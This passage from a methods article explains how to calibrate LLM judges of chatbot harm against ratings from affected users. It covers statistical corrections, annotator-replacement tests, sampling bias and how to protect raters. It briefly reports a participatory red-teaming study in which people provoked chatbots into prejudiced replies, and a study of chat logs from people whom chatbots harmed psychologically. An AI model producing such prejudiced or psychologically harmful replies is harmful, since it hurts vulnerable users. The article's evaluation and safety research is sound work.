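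The judge helps only if its differences from the users vary less than the users' own scores do. If the users' scores had a standard deviation of 1.8, the tester would need about 270 user ratings to get an equally narrow interval without the judge, so the judge saves her about 70. If their standard deviation were 1.3, using the judge this way would make the estimate less precise. A common refinement multiplies the judge's scores in both terms by a weight, which is best set close to zero if the judge is useless. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased, and that a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as the human ratings alone.

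The same subtraction works for yes-or-no verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact variance for that case, so we can compare the methods on the 10,000 replies.

| Method | Share harmful | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 8.0% | 7.5–8.5% |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 12.5% | 9.1–15.9% |
| The 800 user verdicts alone | 12.5% | 10.2–14.8% |
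| Prediction-powered inference | 12.5% | 10.5–14.5% |

The uncorrected judge has by far the narrowest interval, but it is wrong. The tester would get a more precise answer by using only the 800 user verdicts than by correcting the judge's scores for sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues found a similar result when they tested seven model judges on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. None of the judges was accurate enough for the corrected figure to be more precise than the same number of human verdicts, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

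The advantage of correcting for sensitivity and specificity is that it still works when the amount of harm changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't. Suppose more desperate borrowers use the chatbot next month, and the share of harmful replies doubles to 25%. With the same error rates, the judge flags 14%. Correcting this with the old sensitivity and specificity gives the right figure, 25%, while adding the old difference of 4.5 points gives only 18.5%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. So prediction-powered inference is better when the user ratings come from the batch being scored, and correcting for sensitivity and specificity is better when only the amount of harm has changed since users last rated a sample.

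### Whether the judge can replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way for testers to decide whether they can stop asking people altogether. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

The tester leaves out one rater at a time and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that rater agrees more with the remaining raters. Suppose Ana and Ben call a reply harmful, Carla calls it harmless, and the judge calls it harmful. With Carla left out, the judge agrees with both Ana and Ben while Carla agrees with neither, so the judge wins. With Ana left out, the judge and Ana each agree with Ben but not Carla, so they tie, and a tie counts for both.

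A statistical test then compares how often each side wins or ties over all items. Because a model is cheaper than a person, the judge's rate can be slightly lower, by 0.1 if the raters are crowd workers and 0.2 if they are experts. After an adjustment for running several tests at once, the judge passes if it meets this standard against at least half of the raters.

One of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used contains chatbots' replies to queer teenagers, which four experts had rated for emotional support. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed overall, but all six models failed on four of the ten qualities the experts rated. The models tended to fail where the rating required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. Newer models might do better. The larger problem for harm testing is that the raters were experts, so even a pass on every quality would show only that a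 model can stand in for an expert judging replies to these teenagers.

The original test requires the same people to rate many of the same items, which is a lot to ask of someone in distress. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human verdicts on each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement changes. It repeats this many times on resampled data, and the judge passes if the rise in disagreement is reliably no more than a tenth. About 100 items are often enough. With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset.

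Passing the test is weak evidence that a judge reflects the views of small groups. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge for yes-or-no questions, by their measure, always gives the majority verdict. If one borrower in ten finds a reply devastating, that judge's verdict will never reflect it. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately, and did so with conversations rated for safety by people from 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed when the researchers pooled all raters, but three of the four failed when tested against Latinx raters alone. Agreement among the human raters was only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test, so these results are less secure than most.

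Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the judge shares with the raters. If calm crowd workers underestimate panic and a model has learned to do the same, the model will pass easily. The panel of raters therefore has to consist of affected people.

### When the sample isn't random

Companies often already have human verdicts on replies that users complained about or a filter flagged. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show the effect of treating these replies as a random sample. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users had rated their satisfaction with every reply, so the right answer was known. They drew samples in which replies the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others.

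The estimates were biased. Larger samples narrowed the intervals without reducing the bias, so the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this, because the judge's errors on the selected replies differ from its errors on the rest.

In the debt example, suppose harmful replies are twice as likely as harmless ones to reach the sample. The user verdicts alone would then give a harm rate of 22%, and prediction-powered inference about 18%. The correction for sensitivity and specificity would still give 12.5%, because it uses the judge's accuracy on harmful and harmless replies separately. This holds only if selection depends solely on whether the reply was harmful. People probably complain more about obvious harms, which are also easier for the judge to catch. The judge's sensitivity would then look too high, and the corrected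 rate would be too low.

### New models and other groups

A judge's error rates can change from one chatbot to the next, so testers can't safely measure them once and reuse them for every new chatbot, as they would like to. Suppose 12.5% of a newer model's replies are harmful to people in debt, the same as for the old model, but the newer model's replies are more polished, so the judge catches only 30% of the harmful ones. The judge flags 5.5% of all replies. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 7.3%, and the developer reports an improvement even though the rate of harm hasn't changed.

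In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a worse case with real data. Gemma 3 answered 4.8 percentage points more biology exam questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 did, but one judge's uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both chatbots' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, and the whole 95% interval had it behind. A form of prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each chatbot correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

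These were exam answers, but the mathematics isn't specific to exams. Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model separately. Here it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against using a shared correction. But a shared correction can mislead even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally good and the warning signs were mild, yet the shared correction still produced a false difference of 6 to 9 points, depending on the judge.

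Applying a correction from one group of users to another is just as risky, because the error can change direction, as it did between groups in ModelCitizens. Reweighting the first group's ratings to resemble the second group can help under strict conditions. For model judges, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) requires that similar cases get the same verdicts in both groups and that the first sample include every kind of case found in the second. Someone with an eating disorder and someone in debt would give different verdicts on the same dieting advice, so the first condition fails for them.

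### A small group inside a good average

The corrected safety score of 4.2 could also conceal a group for whom the replies are much worse. Suppose 10% of the replies went to borrowers facing eviction. The judge's average is 5.0 for both groups, but the users' scores differ:

| Replies to | User-rated replies | Average difference from the judge | Corrected average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
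| Borrowers facing eviction | 20 | −2.6 | 2.4 | 1.8–3.0 |
| Other borrowers | 180 | −0.6 | 4.4 | 4.2–4.6 |
| Everyone | 200 | −0.8 | 4.2 | 4.0–4.4 |

The interval for borrowers facing eviction is three times as wide as the one for other borrowers, and 20 ratings are too few for the approximation used to calculate it. The best remedy is to plan in advance to sample more of this group's replies, then give each one less weight in the overall average.

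If collecting more ratings is impossible, statisticians can pull each imprecise estimate towards what the other groups would predict, which is called "borrowing strength". In the method of Kawano and colleagues, the weight on a group's own data is σ² / (σ² + d), where σ² is how much groups typically differ and d is the variance of this group's estimate. Here d is about 0.1. If σ² were also 0.1, the weight would be one half, and the estimate for borrowers facing eviction would move from 2.4 to 3.3, halfway to the overall average.

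This smoothing improved the estimates on two datasets where the true answers were known. But estimates can improve overall across dozens of categories and still get worse for the one unusual group a harm tester is looking for. A tester who uses smoothing should report the unsmoothed figure alongside the smoothed one.

### People who can't take part

Some affected people will never be in the sample. *Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025) notes that low energy and lack of motivation make it hard for depressed people to join long evaluations, and that a chatbot with unpredictable replies might harm them. The study used simulated users and a psychotherapist's assessment instead.

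Teenagers can take part, but adults usually do the judging. *YouthSafe* (2025) interviewed 15 people, 11 of them aged 13 to 17, and collected 344 real conversations with chatbots, which three researchers then labelled for risk. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents and experts read conversations between teenagers and AI companions and rated how serious the risks were. Mock and colleagues withhold their full scenarios from publication because some involve suicide methods or abuse, which few people would want to show to a 14-year-old. In all these cases, the tester can calibrate the judge only against another third party, and should say so.

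A tester can't calculate the missing verdicts but can show how much they might matter. Suppose one in five replies went to people too ill to take part, and those who did take part judged 12.5% of the replies to people like them harmful. The overall rate would be 10% if none of the replies to the missing people were harmful, and 30% if all of them were. The true rate is unlikely to be at either extreme, but a tester who reports only "12.5%, plus or minus 2" is assuming that people too ill to answer would have answered like everyone else.

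People who have recovered could act as raters, but they may remember their distress as milder than it was. They are still a useful check on the clinicians, as long as the tester reports the two groups' ratings separately.

### Recruiting and protecting raters

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how the researchers protected participants. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, whom employers and others often look down on, and asked them to provoke chatbots into showing this prejudice.

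The advertisement warned that the study might involve offensive content about people's education. Of the 117 people who showed interest, the researchers excluded seven who reported symptoms such as disturbed sleep or hypervigilance on a trauma questionnaire, and told them where to find counselling. Participants received $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, or about $15 to $19 an hour. The researchers measured their mood and self-esteem before and afterwards. Participants felt stress and had some negative thoughts about their own group, but they also felt a stronger sense of agency because they believed they were protecting others like themselves.

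Rating replies is probably less stressful than provoking a chatbot into insulting you. But these volunteers had passed a screening for trauma, so the results don't show that similar work would be safe for someone in a suicidal crisis.

Screening protects people, but it also removes those a bad reply might hurt most, which makes the harm rate look lower than it is. The tester should keep the screening just as strict, but count the people she excludes and treat them like those too ill to take part.

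Before raters agree to take part, they need to know what kind of replies they will see, and "sensitive content" is too vague a description. They should be able to skip a reply or stop at any point without giving a reason. They should get the full fee even if they stop, because losing money would make it harder to leave, particularly for people in debt. The people who leave are likely to be those whom the replies upset most, so an average over completed ratings will look too good. If the people who leave consent, the tester can record which reply they saw last.

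Short sessions reduce distress and desensitisation. Phutane and colleagues gave each rater at most ten comments. They recruited disabled raters through Prolific, an online research platform, which is quick but misses people who are offline or too unwell for paid tasks. Debt charities and patient groups reach other people, though mostly those who have already looked for help. Recruiting through several routes and comparing the results would show whether the route affects the ratings.

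### Conversations people have already had

Researchers can study donated conversations without exposing anyone to a new harmful reply. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses logs from 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some responded to a survey approved by an ethics board, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by AI. Journalists had independently confirmed some of the events described in the logs.

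Conversation logs donated by people because they were harmed contain replies that no tester could ethically show to a vulnerable person, along with the donor's account of what happened next. Logs selected this way can't show how common harm is, and they don't provide a fair sample of harmless conversations for measuring specificity. But if donors mark the replies they think harmed them, the tester can estimate the judge's sensitivity by checking how many of those replies it flags. This estimate will probably be too high, because harms serious enough to report may also be easier to recognise. A judge that misses many of them is therefore unlikely to catch subtler ones.

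A donated log can reveal intimate details about friends and relatives who never agreed to share them, and rereading it may be painful for the donor. Donors should be able to remove passages, and to hand over a log without rereading it.

### How many people have taken part so far

| Project | Affected people | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Phutane and colleagues | 130 disabled people, and another 40 | The 130 rated comments for toxicity and ableism; the 40 reviewed models' explanations |
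| *Disability Across Cultures* | 130 disabled people in the US and 45 in India | Rated comments that eight models also rated |
| *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias* | 2 autistic adults | Labelled 100 sentences and gave reasons |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 graduates of regional universities | Provoked chatbots into prejudiced replies |
| *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* | 19 people who reported harm | Donated chat logs |
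| *YouthSafe* | 15 teenagers and young adults | Gave interviews; researchers labelled the conversations |

Most of these samples are small, and the researchers mostly used them to compare judgments or find problems, not to correct a harm rate. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) meets one requirement of a calibration study by collecting ratings separately in each country, so it doesn't rely on Americans to speak for disabled people in India.

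Phutane and colleagues also tested three commercial toxicity filters, which gave ableist comments an average toxicity score of 2.5 out of 10, compared with 7.1 from disabled raters. The researchers had sought out ableist comments, so this 4.6-point gap doesn't apply to ordinary posts, and adding it to the filters' score for every comment on a social network would be a mistake.

A proper calibration study wouldn't have to be much larger than the biggest of these projects. If each person rated ten replies, 80 people could provide the 800 verdicts in the debt example, with one verdict per reply. Getting five verdicts per reply would take 400 people, but it would show how much borrowers disagree with one another.
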